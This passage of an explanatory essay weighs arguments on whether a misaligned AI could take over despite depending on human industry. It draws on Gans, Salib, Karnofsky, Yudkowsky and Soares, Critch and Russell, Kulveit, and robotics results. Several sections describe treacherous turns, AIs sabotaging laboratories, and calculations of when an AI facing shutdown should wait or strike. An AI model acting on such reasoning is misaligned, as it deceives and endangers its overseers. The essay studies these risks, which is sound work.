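He considers the third row by far the most likely. To improve itself deliberately, an AI must understand that it has goals and that a more capable AI might pursue them in unexpected ways. An AI that understands this needs little more to see the risk. He expects alignment to come last because there seem to be far more ways to build a capable AI than to build one that is also aligned. He therefore predicted that progress would level off at roughly human ability until someone solved alignment, "at least if the AIs have any say". On the Lawfare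 podcast he said more cautiously that the danger would be "somewhat lower" than in the standard story if awareness of the risk came first.

AI systems already help to train their successors, which is how Willison (2026), a software blogger, defines recursive self-improvement. This does not refute Salib's argument, because developers decide to train the successors, but it shows how much the argument depends on whether the AIs have any say in that decision.

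Salib also thinks the dangerous rows are less worrying than they look. An AI is likely to learn to align before it learns to improve only if alignment is the easier problem. People can already improve AI, so in that case they should soon solve alignment too. *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* offers less hope about such a world, arguing that none of the leading AI companies has credibly shown that it would do the right thing when the time came.

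### Whether copies can trust one another

An AI that copied itself exactly might avoid the problem, since it would not have to train anything new. Salib accepts that the copies would have identical goals, but gives two reasons they might not work well together. First, large groups such as companies and governments often act in ways that do not match their members' goals. Second, the goal might refer to the AI itself. If an AI wants to maximise the metal that *it* bends, each copy will want the same for itself, and they will compete for metal. He expects such goals to be common, because training usually rewards an AI for what it does and not for what happens elsewhere.

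The goal of Bostrom's paperclip maximiser is for paperclips to exist, whoever makes them, so its copies would have no reason to fight over wire. If an AI learned its goal by being rewarded for its own output, its copies might well be rivals.

Copies also stop being exact once they learn. After a year running a steelworks, a copy would have new skills and might have a different goal. The original could delete each copy after a short task and forbid it to make copies of its own, but the original would then lose any skills that the copy had learned and could not pass on. Even copies whose goals had not changed might disagree, for example about where to build a paperclip factory, because they had seen different things. That conflict is much milder than the one in Gans's model, where the offspring wants power and has no interest in paperclips.

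Copies of the optimiser make Gans's first assumption hard to defend. One copy could specialise in hacking and another in metallurgy while both still wanted only paperclips, just as a surgeon and an anaesthetist can both want the patient to live. Salib notes that a review of AI safety research had questioned Gans's assumptions as early as 2017. If the optimiser can trust its copies to share its goal, it could also use them to run the internal markets that would help it plan production.

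### Whether an AI could solve the problem for itself

Gans considered a parent that tries to write a better contract by giving its offspring the goal of gaining enough power to collect resources and then handing them over. But the offspring could never be certain that it had finished, which is the same doubt that keeps Bostrom's AI recounting its paperclips. If it switched itself off, it could not come back when its parent needed it. It would therefore stay on and keep gaining power, using resources that the parent wanted for paperclips.

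This gives the two AIs something to disagree about, but the parent would not necessarily end up with nothing. Suppose the offspring took all 100 units in the earlier example, spent 90 on power and gave the parent 10. A parent that could get only 5 by trading would still be better off.

A superintelligence might also find a solution that people have missed. According to *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine*, every AI company's plan for alignment depends on using AI to solve it. If those plans are realistic, an AI could presumably use the same methods to align its successors with itself.

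Salib accepts this possibility. In his account, an AI that solves alignment goes back to improving itself, and a superhuman AI would probably solve it before people did. The pause he describes therefore lasts until alignment is solved, and it helps people only if they use the time to solve it first.

A paperclip maximiser might have a shorter pause than most AIs, because it only has to convey that it wants paperclips, whereas people who want to align an AI have to convey many things they care about, including some they can't define. Salib's example of bending and casting suggests that this advantage may be small, because even a simple goal can change in training.

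### Growing stronger without an heir

Gans acknowledges that his result depends on an AI becoming a different agent when it improves. If one AI could learn to gain power and still hold itself to its original goal, the takeover would again be possible. He leaves the question of whether an AI could do this to AI researchers and philosophers.

In a comment on the AI Alignment Forum, Salib argued that an AI takes the same risk whether it builds a successor or rewrites its own code. It could not count on undoing a mistake, because a version with new goals would try to keep them. A careful AI might leave an unmodified copy in charge and test the new version in isolation. But a clever enough new version could make a treacherous turn against the optimiser, behaving well only until the tests were over.

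Some improvements carry much less risk. Salib agreed on the AI Alignment Forum that slightly faster processors would be less likely to change an AI's goals, and suggested that his argument was about improvements that could plausibly change them in unplanned ways. The argument is easier to defend because it is much narrower. An AI could learn more chemistry, run on more chips and use ordinary software without changing its goal of making paperclips. Salib doubts that such cautious steps would transform its abilities as much as bolder ones, though he says it is hard to be certain.

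Salib, like Heninger, thinks that people would be more likely to notice an AI that had to build a chip factory to get better hardware. This offers little protection if people are already building chip factories and selling the chips to anyone who runs AI.

All of this assumes that the AI wants to keep its present goal. Naudé (2022), in *The Future Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, describes an AI that might change its own goal, for instance after failing to achieve it because its picture of the world was wrong. An AI willing to do that would have less reason to object to a successor with different goals.

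### Taking the risk under threat

People understand the risks of building more capable AI and build it anyway, partly because they expect their rivals to. Salib thinks AIs might be better at coordinating to hold back. They might be able to read each other's code, copies of the same AI could predict what each other would do, and at first only a few AIs might have to agree. But he notes that people are likely to stop running old models once they have better ones, so an AI that held back might be shut down before it had solved alignment.

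Suppose a successor built today would have a 10 per cent chance of sharing the AI's goals, and ten years of research would raise this to 90 per cent. Ignoring any paperclips it makes in the meantime, the AI should wait if it has a better than one in nine chance of surviving those ten years. If it faces a 10 per cent risk of shutdown each year, it has about a 35 per cent chance of surviving, so it should wait. If the yearly risk is 20 per cent, its chance falls to just under 11 per cent, and it should build the successor now. On these figures, people who increased the threat of shutdown could give the AI a reason to build a successor that probably wouldn't share its goals.

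### Dangers that would remain

Gans thinks the greater risk is the old-fashioned one that a person builds an AI to gain power and it succeeds. His proof does not rule this out, because it shows only that an AI without the goal of gaining power will not create one that has it. The person would face the control problem too, but might not understand it, or might decide that losing to a rival was worse.

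People could also give power to an AI that was meant to do something harmless. The paperclip AI in the model starts with no power, so it has to create a dangerous AI to get any. An AI that already ran factories and power stations for paying customers would start with more. If it ever became stronger than everyone else, it could take what it wanted without creating another AI.

Salib lists other dangers that do not depend on self-improvement. AIs no more capable than people could hack computers, deceive people or control weapons, and people could use them to make chemical or biological weapons. People might also improve AI well beyond human ability themselves, perhaps with the help of narrow tools that have no concept of their own goals and so no reason to protect them.

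AIs that feared their successors might try to stop people from building those successors. Salib suggests that they could corrupt researchers' data, put bugs in their code or damage their hardware, and that this might save humanity from superintelligence. But AIs that could secretly sabotage every leading laboratory would already have a good deal of power over the people working there.

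## The view that dependence delays an optimiser but does not stop it

Most people who expect an AI takeover accept that the AI would start out dependent on human industry. They expect it to use that industry until it has a replacement, so they focus on how long the dependence would last and who would be stronger when it ended. Heninger's argument is compatible with this view, because the AI's reason to keep people alive would last only as long as it needed them.

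### The advantage of waiting

The AI in Bostrom's treacherous turn cooperates while it is weak. Holden Karnofsky adds in Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* that it would avoid any takeover attempt that people might detect and stop. Such an AI could decide to take over before it knows how to run a power station. Until it learns, it needs the engineers to keep working, as any other customer does. People could learn very little about its goal from its good behaviour in those years, because a well-meaning AI would behave the same way.

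An invented example shows how much an AI might gain by waiting. Suppose it has a 50 per cent chance of overpowering people if it tries, but only a 2 per cent chance of keeping industry running afterwards. It has to do both, so its chance of success is 1 per cent. Now suppose people keep automating factories and power stations for ordinary commercial reasons, and this doubles the AI's chance of keeping industry running each year until it reaches 100 per cent. After six years, its chance of success if it tries is 50 per cent. If there is a 5 per cent risk each year that someone will discover its plan or replace it, it has about a 74 per cent chance of lasting that long. Waiting therefore raises its overall chance of success from 1 per cent to about 37 per cent.

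More generally, let *p* be the chance of success now, *p*′ the chance a year from now, and *h* the risk of discovery or replacement in between. If the AI cares only about taking over, it should wait another year if

(1 − *h*)*p*′ > *p*

In the example this holds until the sixth year, when industry no longer needs people and the chance of success stops rising.

A long period of dependence could lead an AI to abandon a takeover attempt rather than postpone it. If industry took 20 years to automate and the AI had a 30 per cent risk each year of being shut down or replaced, its chance of lasting that long would be less than one in a thousand. It might then do better to make paperclips by trading. But an AI that expected its owners to replace it within months might attempt a takeover at once, even with a 1 per cent chance of success, because it would have little to lose.

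### Why usefulness might not protect people

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, president of the AI safety organisation Machine Intelligence Research Institute, do not expect an AI to keep people on as workers once it has other options. They make their case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). In *Resources for Chapter 5*, on the book's website, they write that humans "aren't the most efficient solution to almost any problem".

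On this view, a human worker is only one of a vast number of ways to arrange matter to do a job. People evolved to survive and have children, not to draw wire, so a body that needs food, sleep and clean air is very unlikely to be the best wire-drawing machine that physics allows.

Soares adds, in Clearer Thinking's *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025), that an AI that cared about people a little might still change them, as people who found wolves useful bred them into dogs. He expects an AI that cares about something else to build its own infrastructure and harm people as a side effect, as builders kill ants when they put up a skyscraper.

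He also points out that humans started out naked on the savannah and worked their way up to chip factories. They had no supply chain to begin with, so intelligent creatures can build supply chains from nothing. This took people a very long time, but in *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, another page on the book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that a superintelligence could think at least 10,000 times as fast as a human. At that speed, a year's thought would take less than an hour, though physical processes such as concrete setting would take as long as they do now.

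The claim about efficiency is most convincing for the distant future, when the AI can choose among all the machines it might ever build. Just after a takeover, it would have only the machines that already exist, and people may be the only option for many jobs in a steelworks. Lawfare's review of the book says it is unsettled whether a misaligned AI would succeed in taking over and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman AI. The answers to both questions affect whether the AI would ever get to choose between people and machines.

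### Hundreds of millions of remote workers

In his own argument, Karnofsky imagines AIs that can do anything a person working remotely from a computer could do, but no more. He thinks they would be dangerous even without superintelligence because there would be so many of them.

Training an AI takes far more computing than running it. Karnofsky assumes that the first AI of this sort takes 10³⁰ arithmetic operations to train and 10¹⁴ operations a second to run. The computers that trained it could therefore supply 10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds of its work, which is more than 300 million years. Its makers could run about 300 million copies for a year each. That many copies would equal about 6 per cent of the world's working-age population, and over a thousand times the workforce of Google or Intel.

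He took these figures from a forecasting report, choosing ones that fit such an AI arriving around 2036. The conclusion would hold even if the figures contained quite large errors. If running a copy took a hundred times as much computing, there would still be about three million copies, which is more than the number of active and reserve personnel in the US armed forces.

The copies could then earn money as scientists, software engineers or traders, and use it to rent more computers. They could also look for ways to run more copies on the same chips. Karnofsky thinks they could number in the billions and their economy could become at least as big as the human one. They would have no hands, but they could operate robots remotely and recruit people to rent buildings and servers.

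Read's pencil example supports Karnofsky's argument. A shopper can buy a pencil without knowing anything about graphite or cedar, because the people who do know respond to prices. An AI with money could buy steel, transport and repairs in the same way, as long as people were willing to sell to it. Dispersed knowledge is therefore much less of an obstacle to an AI that buys what it needs from the economy than to one that tries to replace the economy.

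Hardware would be a tighter limit. The copies could rent only computers that already existed, and renting more of them would raise the price. Their number would then grow only as fast as chip factories or better software allowed.

Karnofsky agrees that switching off the servers would make things harder for the AIs, but he expects that by then people will have spread them throughout the economy because they are profitable, and he thinks a large enough population of AIs would find somewhere safe to run. He says rival companies' AIs would not keep one another in check if they would rather cooperate with one another than with people. He expects some warning signs, but compares the situation to a civil war, in which people can go from not fighting to fighting very quickly once they see a chance of winning.

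All of this shows what the AIs could do if they worked together. Karnofsky assumes they would and leaves the reasons for another essay. If Gans and Salib are right that AIs with different goals would have trouble trusting one another, the relevant number is how many AIs share a goal, which could be far smaller than the total.

### A way round the supply chain

In older versions of the takeover story, the AI could avoid most of this earning and hiring by using molecular manufacturing, the molecule-scale machinery that Bostrom expected a superintelligence to develop quickly. The classic text on molecular manufacturing is the engineer Eric Drexler's *Nanosystems* (1992).

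Yudkowsky and Soares argue from biology that such machines are possible. An alga is a solar-powered factory about a thousandth of a millimetre wide, and a population of algae can double in less than a day. Each alga contains ribosomes, molecular machines that assemble proteins according to genetic instructions. Most proteins make poor building material because weak forces hold them in shape, but they can help to assemble harder things, such as bone. An AI might therefore use proteins to make a first set of crude tools, use those to make more precise ones from stronger materials, and continue until it had a machine that could place single atoms and copy itself.

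Drexler calculated that such machines could double in number every hour, using sunlight for power and air for raw material. Trees build themselves largely from carbon in the air. If nothing ran short, one gram of these machines would become about 17 tonnes in a day and about 280 million tonnes in two. In the input-output table, a single industry would replace steel, energy and machines, and its only inputs would be sunlight, air and its own product. The paperclips would have to be made of something like diamond, because air contains no iron.

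Nobody has built a factory like this. Yudkowsky and Soares guess that a superintelligence could, because they think the work is mostly thinking and expect the testing to be fairly short. Sceptics expect years of laboratory work, however clever the designer. Algae show that tiny factories can copy themselves, but they don't show that anyone could design one to make whatever they liked, and they also need water and minerals. The disagreement is hard to settle partly because so few people have worked on it. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* says that almost nobody is trying to estimate how long a superintelligence would take to develop a given technology, or what resources it would need.

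Several recent versions of the takeover story leave out molecular manufacturing, at least until late in the story. Yudkowsky and Soares deliberately give the AI in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* no general ability to build things atom by atom during its takeover. They say that a superintelligence would probably have an overwhelming technological lead but wouldn't need one to win. *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?* explains that a faster story would have felt less plausible. Tiny molecular machines appear only in the ninth chapter, where, according to *Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?*, the AI pushes its technology to the limits of physics.

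*The industrial explosion* reorders events in a similar way. It describes three stages, in which AI first directs human workers, then runs factories staffed by robots, and finally develops nanotechnology. Molecular machines therefore arrive after the AI has built its own economy, whereas in earlier accounts they let it leave the human economy at the start.

This makes the takeover more plausible but also easier to stop, because an AI that needs years of mining, building and robot-making gives people far more chances to notice than one that needs a laboratory for a few weeks. Heninger's objection relies on those chances. But people paying for the automation would have no reason to be alarmed by it, so his objection is strongest against steps that make no commercial sense, which a patient AI would have reason to avoid.

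### Worker, founder and manager

Economists usually distinguish labour, which people do, from capital, such as buildings and machines. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who also thinks that an AI could rebuild industry from salvaged parts, argued in 2025 that this distinction makes economists worse at thinking about advanced AI. They tend to treat it as capital, like an injection-moulding machine, which does not start companies or seize power. The AI Byrnes has in mind could found a firm and run it for years, do research, and learn to operate an unfamiliar robot after very little practice, and in those respects it would be more like labour.

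He thinks such an AI would also upset the usual account of how markets settle. When manufacturers make more of an ordinary product, its price falls until making still more is not worthwhile. Extra human workers need not make work less valuable in the long run, because they find new things to do, but their number grows slowly. AI workers could also find new things to do, and manufacturers would produce them like other products, learning to make each one more cheaply than the last.

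Suppose an AI worker costs $20,000 a year to run and earns $30,000. Its owners will want more AI workers. If the number of workers soon grows tenfold, and experience cuts the cost of each to $15,000 while earnings hold up, the owners will have an even stronger reason to add more. Byrnes sees no price at which this growth would stop. He compares it to humanity's growth from a few thousand people to eight billion.

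One reader replied that a market can balance supply and demand and still grow over time. The reader expected shortages of chips and electricity to slow that growth, since it can go no faster than its slowest input allows. Byrnes answered that AIs would design around scarce parts. He cited the human brain, which runs on little more than sugar and oxygen, as proof that intelligence needs no rare materials.

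Byrnes's last complaint is that economics courses teach why trade is better than isolation but neglect the option of "killing people and taking their stuff". This is a fair criticism of anyone who answers the takeover scenario with Ricardo's theorem alone. It does not apply to Thompson, whose AI steals, taxes and enslaves, and Restrepo explicitly models machines that can do every kind of valuable work. Byrnes says he does not mean all economists.

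Another reader asked Byrnes what such AIs would consume, since goods are normally produced for somebody who wants them. He replied that an economy does not need consumers who want films and fast cars. Jeff Bezos built Amazon and now spends about $2 billion a year of the proceeds on rockets. A paperclip maximiser with money would likewise be a customer, with unlimited demand for one thing.

### An economy without customers

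The blogger Scott Alexander went further and imagined an economy with no final customer. His Slate Star Codex post *Ascended Economy?* begins with a company that makes batteries for electric cars. Its inventor wants to help humanity, its workers have families to support, its chief executive wants a yacht, and a mother needs a car to take her child to football. Then the company replaces the inventor, the workers and the chief executive with software and robots, because each change raises profits. An automated fund buys the shares, and the batteries now go into lorries that carry raw materials between other automated companies. If this happened everywhere, the economy could keep opening mines and building railways, and might even reach other planets, without benefiting anyone.

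In Alexander's smallest example, one firm turns steel into mining robots, another uses mining robots to produce steel, and each accepts the other's product as payment. They can keep going only if a robot mines enough ore to produce at least as much steel as it took to build. If a robot takes two tons of steel to build and mines enough ore for three before it wears out, the firms' stock of steel grows by half each round, but if it mines enough for only one and a half, the stock shrinks until nothing is left. A real loop would also have to supply its own electricity, transport and spare parts, and Alexander says he doesn't know whether a whole economy could do that.

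The best objection to his idea, which he raises himself, is that demand starts with people. The first companies had to sell to people, the next ones could sell to those companies, and so on. Nobody would pay to set up a loop that served no one, so loops would form only by accident. Ownership works the same way. If one fund owns another, there should still be a person at the end of the chain.

Alexander mentions two pricing programs that reacted to each other until they had accidentally raised the price of a book about flies to more than $20 million. Those programs only changed a price, and a loop that produced steel by accident would be much more surprising.

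He also suggests that a company a hundred steps from any consumer might drift far from what people want, even if each step introduced only a small error. If every company did 99 per cent of what the one before it needed, and the losses multiplied, the hundredth would do only 37 per cent of what consumers wanted. Markets often correct such errors, but only as long as consumers have money to spend. A driver who gets a bad battery stops buying that brand, and the battery maker then complains to its own suppliers.

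Alexander did not predict this future. He expected a superintelligence to arrive before anyone had time to build a whole economy around AI.

### The production web

The loop could form without an accident if competition pushed firms into it. The computer scientists Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell (2023) tell a story in *TASRA* in which this happens. Companies buy software to help managers make decisions, and the managers find that it can do nearly all their work. Firms that hand over more control can negotiate and deliver faster. They also prefer to deal with equally fast firms, so a company that insists on human managers loses customers. Eventually almost every company has either fully automated or closed.

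In Critch and Russell's scenario, people do well at first. Goods become cheaper, and many workers leave their jobs with generous payments. Automated firms in materials, construction, property, utilities and freight begin trading with factories whose robots can make almost anything. Together they form a "production web", which needs nothing from any company outside it. Even the firms' directors cannot tell whether the firms are serving people or just keeping them content. By the time everyone agrees that something is wrong, people depend on the web for their basic needs, and it is using up farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

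In this story, interdependence causes the harm. Each firm has to keep pace with its suppliers and customers, so none can slow down alone. People are in the same position. Critch and Russell compare them to ants that feed on acacia trees until they can digest nothing else, and then have to protect the trees. Heninger argued that an AI could not safely destroy the people who ran its power stations, but in this story people cannot safely shut down the machines, because doing so might bring decades of hardship and possibly famine.

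Critch and Russell offer real cases as partial parallels. In the flash crash of 2010, trading programs from many companies reacted to one another and wiped more than a trillion dollars off the US stock market within minutes. Nobody had planned the crash, but people were able to step in and reverse the damage. The oil industry is an example of something people built and then struggled to restrain. It is less worrying than it looks, because many of those who resist closing it down simply want the fuel.

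Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, made a strong objection to an earlier version of the story. He asked why companies would stop benefiting their owners if their AI managers did what the owners wanted. He argued that an owner who could no longer buy food would tell the company to produce some. An honest AI manager would also warn the board where things were heading, and other companies' AI managers would have the same reason to seek an agreement. He accepted that competition would make everyone invest heavily, but said this did not explain why nobody would receive the eventual proceeds. He suspected that the story depended on AIs not doing what their owners wanted, which would make it a version of the usual alignment problem.

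Critch replied that an AI could satisfy its board and still be part of the process. In his scenario, the board at first meets the AI regularly to correct its decisions. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the AI to carry on without meetings, though the AI may advise against this. Every board wishes the others would stop doing the same, but the boards fail to agree, and competition law may make agreement harder. He added that small departures from what people want can build up over many decisions.

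The disagreement is partly about how much a company would lose by looking after its owners. If the meetings cost it a fraction of 1 per cent of its profits, competition would be unlikely to end them. If they halved its speed in a market where the fastest bidder gets the contract, it might have to drop them. Christiano thought preserving human values would sacrifice very little in the long run. Critch agreed about the long run but thought the early advantage of ignoring those values could be large enough to decide who survived.

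Governments could also change the terms of competition, for example by requiring every company to hold the meetings. Critch and Russell recommend regulation, and point to the US Food and Drug Administration, which protects people from harms too gradual for any one customer to notice. Alexander was less hopeful about regulating automated companies. He imagined a taxi app that took payment in cryptocurrency and paid for its own computing, so that a government could arrest its programmer without stopping it. Heavy industry would be much easier to find because a steelworks stands in one place, and a government that still controls its police can close it.

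### When people's work no longer matters

The two main safeguards against a production web are demand from people and action by governments. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that both depend on people's work and that automation could weaken them together.

People who hold this view accept that today's economy mostly serves people. Consumers account for about 70 per cent of spending in the United States, and about 60 per cent of national income goes to workers. But most people have money to spend only because somebody needs their labour. If AI did the work instead, the money would go to whoever owned or controlled the AI, and production would shift towards what they bought. Demand would still come from people at first, but their share would fall unless governments redistributed income on an unprecedented scale.

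Kulveit and colleagues make a similar argument about the state. Governments have needed citizens to pay taxes, serve in armies and obey the law without constant force, which has given even autocrats some reason to keep them healthy and educated. A government funded by taxes on AI companies would have less reason to do so. Those companies could also use their profits to influence laws and public opinion in favour of more automation, which would increase their profits. This argument doesn't require any AI to plan or want a takeover.

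People might remain rich for a long time while this happened. In what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people have plenty to live on but less and less say over what the economy does. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy looks prosperous. Suppose the economy grows a thousandfold while people's share of income falls from 100 per cent to 1 per cent. They then have ten times as much money as before. But if AI companies bid up the price of land in proportion to the size of the economy, land costs a thousand times as much, and people can afford only a hundredth of what they had. They might then be short of food even though they had plenty of entertainment.

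People could resist this tendency. While voters still had power, they could tax AI companies or give every citizen a permanent share in them. Kulveit and colleagues reply that nobody has "a concrete plausible plan" for stopping the process, which is a weaker claim than saying that nobody could make one. As the case of land suggests, a government could also reserve enough farmland and energy for people, whatever anyone else offered to pay. This would work only while the government had the power and a reason to enforce it.

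*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises the assumption, common to several such scenarios, that technical progress continues uninterrupted while people lose control. A war, a shortage of chips or a public revolt could interrupt it. An interruption would help people most if it came early. Kulveit and colleagues expect workers and firms to stop investing in human skills once they think a machine will soon do the job, which may be years before it can. If the machines stopped after that, people would have to run the factories again, and the later this happened, the fewer of them would know how.

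## Whether machines can learn what workers cannot write down

When people stop running a factory, they take with them much know-how that nobody wrote down. An AI trying to run the factory without them would need this tacit knowledge, and people disagree about whether a machine can acquire it.

The philosopher Michael Polanyi summed up tacit knowledge as "we can know more than we can tell". Cosmos Institute holds that such knowledge belongs to a particular person in a particular situation. In its example, a bank manager judges borrowers well because she has spent years dealing with people in one town, and more computing power would not give a machine the same sense. The sociologist Harry Collins says some tacit knowledge belongs to society as a whole, not to any one person. According to Taber's (2013) review of Collins's 2010 book, Collins thinks this explains why people can do things that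 depend on understanding a social setting and machines cannot.

Others, including Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, expect machines to pick up much of this knowledge from data. Apprentices learn more from examples and practice than from explanations. A baker who cannot explain how she judges dough could not teach a machine by talking to it, but the machine might still learn from examples of her work.

### Copying a laser

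In the early 1970s Collins studied how the skill of building a TEA laser, a gas laser that works at atmospheric pressure, spread between laboratories. His paper *The TEA Set* (1974) follows seven British laboratories that had built or were building one. A Canadian defence laboratory first operated a TEA laser in 1968 and announced it in 1970. The equipment cost only £500 to £2,000, and anyone who had built the simpler version could build another in a few days.

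Nobody Collins spoke to had built a laser from written sources alone, although several had tried and there was plenty to read. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned a laboratory with a working laser, or had exchanged staff with it. Two attempts failed because the person giving advice had all the details but had never built a laser.

Some of what the builders lacked was simple once somebody noticed it. In an interview with Physics Today, Collins gave the example of a large capacitor that the circuit diagram shows connected to the top electrode. Someone working from the diagram would naturally put this heavy object on the bench, but the lead to the electrode would then be too long for the laser to work. Someone who had seen a working laser would build a frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode.

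That advice fits in a sentence, so at least some of the missing knowledge could have been written down. The people with working lasers had left things out because they didn't know which details mattered. One developer had four contradictory theories of how the laser worked. Experts also insisted on things that did not matter. One laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the shape had to be very precise. A British laboratory found the electrodes impossible to make. Another filed them roughly to shape, an American one used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked.

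Rivalry also caused some of the trouble. Scientists answered visitors' questions but did not always mention what the visitors hadn't asked about. We therefore can't tell from the study how much of the difficulty came from skill that is hard to put into words and how much from people keeping quiet.

The TEA laser case is good evidence that an AI could not learn every trade by reading about it, but much weaker evidence that it could not learn by trial and error. The Canadians who built the first TEA laser had nobody to copy, and they succeeded by trial and error after others had assured them that the principle could not work. An AI with a laboratory could do the same, though it might take a long time. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2000) describes Russian measurements of a property of sapphire that Western scientists took twenty years to repeat, partly because they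 lacked the Russians' tacit knowledge.

### From Taiwan to Arizona

Chipmaking takes far more skill than building a small laser, and TSMC has spent years moving it from Taiwan to a site near Phoenix, Arizona. At first the company could not find enough skilled staff to install its equipment, according to Fortune (2024). It delayed full production at its first plant from 2024 to 2025 and the start of its second from 2026 to 2027 or 2028.

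TSMC dealt with the shortage by moving people. It sent more than 1,000 Taiwanese engineers to Arizona on three-year postings, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Flags Four Key Challenges in Arizona Buildout* (2026). *The Silicon Leash* says that American engineers had to spend 12 to 18 months training in Taiwan.

The plant then caught up quickly. It began trial production in April 2024, and 3DTested's *TSMC Arizona achieves production yields similar to those at its fabs* reported that its yield, the share of its chips that worked, matched that of a TSMC plant in Taiwan. In October 2024 the head of TSMC's American business said the yield was 4 per cent higher than at comparable Taiwanese plants, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC Arizona fab delivers 4% more yield than comparable facilities in Taiwan*. By May 2026 the plant was mass-producing 4-nanometre chips and making a profit, and TSMC planned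 to make the more advanced 3-nanometre chips in Arizona from the second half of 2027.

Samsung uses the same ASML machines as TSMC, and *The Silicon Leash* says Samsung has been trying to match TSMC's yields since 2018 or 2019. TSMC's Arizona plant matched them about six months after its first trial runs. The plant had TSMC's engineers, but it also had TSMC's recipes and machine settings, which Samsung lacks, so the engineers may not fully explain the difference.

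This transfer of skill has to be repeated. Sohail reported in December 2025, in *TSMC’s Arizona Plant Is Sending Engineers In Batches To Taiwan*, that Arizona's engineers were going to Taiwan to learn to make 3- and 2-nanometre chips. Many of the Taiwanese engineers in Arizona are now nearing the end of their postings. Because TSMC moved the skill from one group of people to another, its experience cannot show whether a machine could have learned it.

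### What driverless cars have learned

Driving was Polanyi's example of a skill that theory alone could not teach, and machines now do it on a large scale. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, was operating in 14 cities by September 2026 (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). In California alone, it gave 1,528,823 driverless rides that month, according to the state regulator's data (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*).

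By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. According to its figures, average human drivers covering the same distance in the same areas would have been in about 58 crashes that killed or seriously injured someone. Waymo's cars were in about three, or 95 per cent fewer, and they were in 82 per cent fewer crashes that injured anyone.

Waymo made this comparison itself and accepts that it is imperfect. People do not report every crash to the police, so the company raised the human figure for injury crashes to allow for an estimated 32 per cent that go unreported. Without that adjustment, the reduction would still be about 74 per cent. Analysts quoted by Quartz (2026) raised another limitation, that the cars drive only on city roads the company has already mapped.

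Cosmos Institute accepts that the cars work but thinks driving is an easy case. Driving mostly means seeing things and moving in response, whereas the bank manager has to interpret what another person means. The distinction is reasonable, but much of a paperclip maximiser's work is more like driving. Rolling steel and drawing wire depend on forces, temperatures and positions, not on anyone's intentions. The AI would need the bank manager's kind of judgement mainly while it still had to buy from people, persuade them or deceive them.

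### Robots that work with their hands

A factory worker's hands do a much greater variety of things than a car, which only has to steer and change speed. The best results from 2026 suggest that robots can learn some of them very well. In April the robotics company Generalist announced a model called GEN-1, which it first trained on more than half a million hours of data, much of it from devices that people wore while doing ordinary activities. It then gave the model about an hour of robot data for each new task. Here is how often GEN-1 succeeded, compared with the company's previous model and with a version without the general training.

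| Task | No general training | Previous model | GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing robot vacuum cleaners | 2% | 50% | 99% |
| Folding boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Packing phones | 42% | 62% | 99% |

GEN-1 serviced more than 200 vacuum cleaners in a row without help. The table supports the view that enough examples can replace explanation, since the general training used people's movements rather than their descriptions of them. But Generalist chose which tasks to show, and it says that some others it tried did not reach 99 per cent.

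A trial at a Siemens factory in Germany went less well. In *A Factory-Floor Deployment Case Study of VLA Pipelines for Industrial Packaging Task*, Zhu, Schmitt and colleagues (2026) tried to teach a pair of robot arms to pick up a transparent bag, containing a manual and a cable, from a pile and tuck it into a box so that the lid would close. They recorded 2,535 demonstrations, about ten hours' worth, by steering the arms with a virtual-reality headset. The final success rate "did not meet expectations". In 65 per cent of the failures, something from the bag was left on top of the product.

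People who do this job shake the bag to settle its contents and curl it to fit the gap. The researchers had to give up both techniques. Shaking was hard to demonstrate consistently by remote control, and the model had no memory to keep track of a repeated movement. They also found that many failures began with a poor camera view. The written description of even a simple packing job can therefore leave out much of what the work involves, although these problems arose with a particular set of arms, cameras and software and do not show that machines cannot learn to shake a bag.

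Assembling parts that must fit closely is harder still. *FurnitureVLA* (2026) reports that a robot system succeeded 80 per cent of the time on average at assembling furniture with magnetic joints. When the researchers allowed only a quarter as much error in lining up the parts, success fell to 18 per cent.

Voigt and Haddadin (2026) report in *Models Matter* that robot arms learned manual jobs much better with some built-in knowledge of physics than by standard trial and error. They tested 22 jobs, such as plugging in a USB-C connector or fitting a key, where friction and springy contacts matter and a camera shows little of what is happening. With 500 attempts per job, the standard methods succeeded 46 per cent of the time on average, even when the researchers counted only the better of two methods for each job. In one set of experiments, the robots damaged or destroyed up to 31 objects.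 The researchers' own system started with a description of how the arm moves, how it should yield on contact, and the stages of an insertion, so it only had to find the right forces, speeds and angles by trial. It learned each job in under an hour and succeeded every time.

They then tried it on four real assembly jobs from manufacturing companies, running each at least 50 times. Every step succeeded every time except one, which succeeded 98 per cent of the time. Each arm worked at a quarter to a third of a person's speed. Voigt and Haddadin conclude that the system needs knowledge of the physics, whether engineers supply it or the machine learns it. They did not test large models trained like GEN-1, so their comparison does not show whether such a model would learn the physics by itself.

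If an optimiser had to learn thousands of trades, the number of examples each one took would matter a great deal. Skild AI, another robotics company, has a model that can learn a task from one video. NVIDIA, whose technology Skild uses, reports that in one test a robot was potting plants 11 minutes after Skild began recording the demonstration. On new tasks, the model succeeded at about 66 per cent of individual steps, against 9 per cent for a similar system. At that rate, if it could not retry a failed step, it would finish a five-step task only about one time in eight. A later Generalist model also learns from a single demonstration, but IoT Tech News (2026) described its success rates as modest and its tasks as short and simple.

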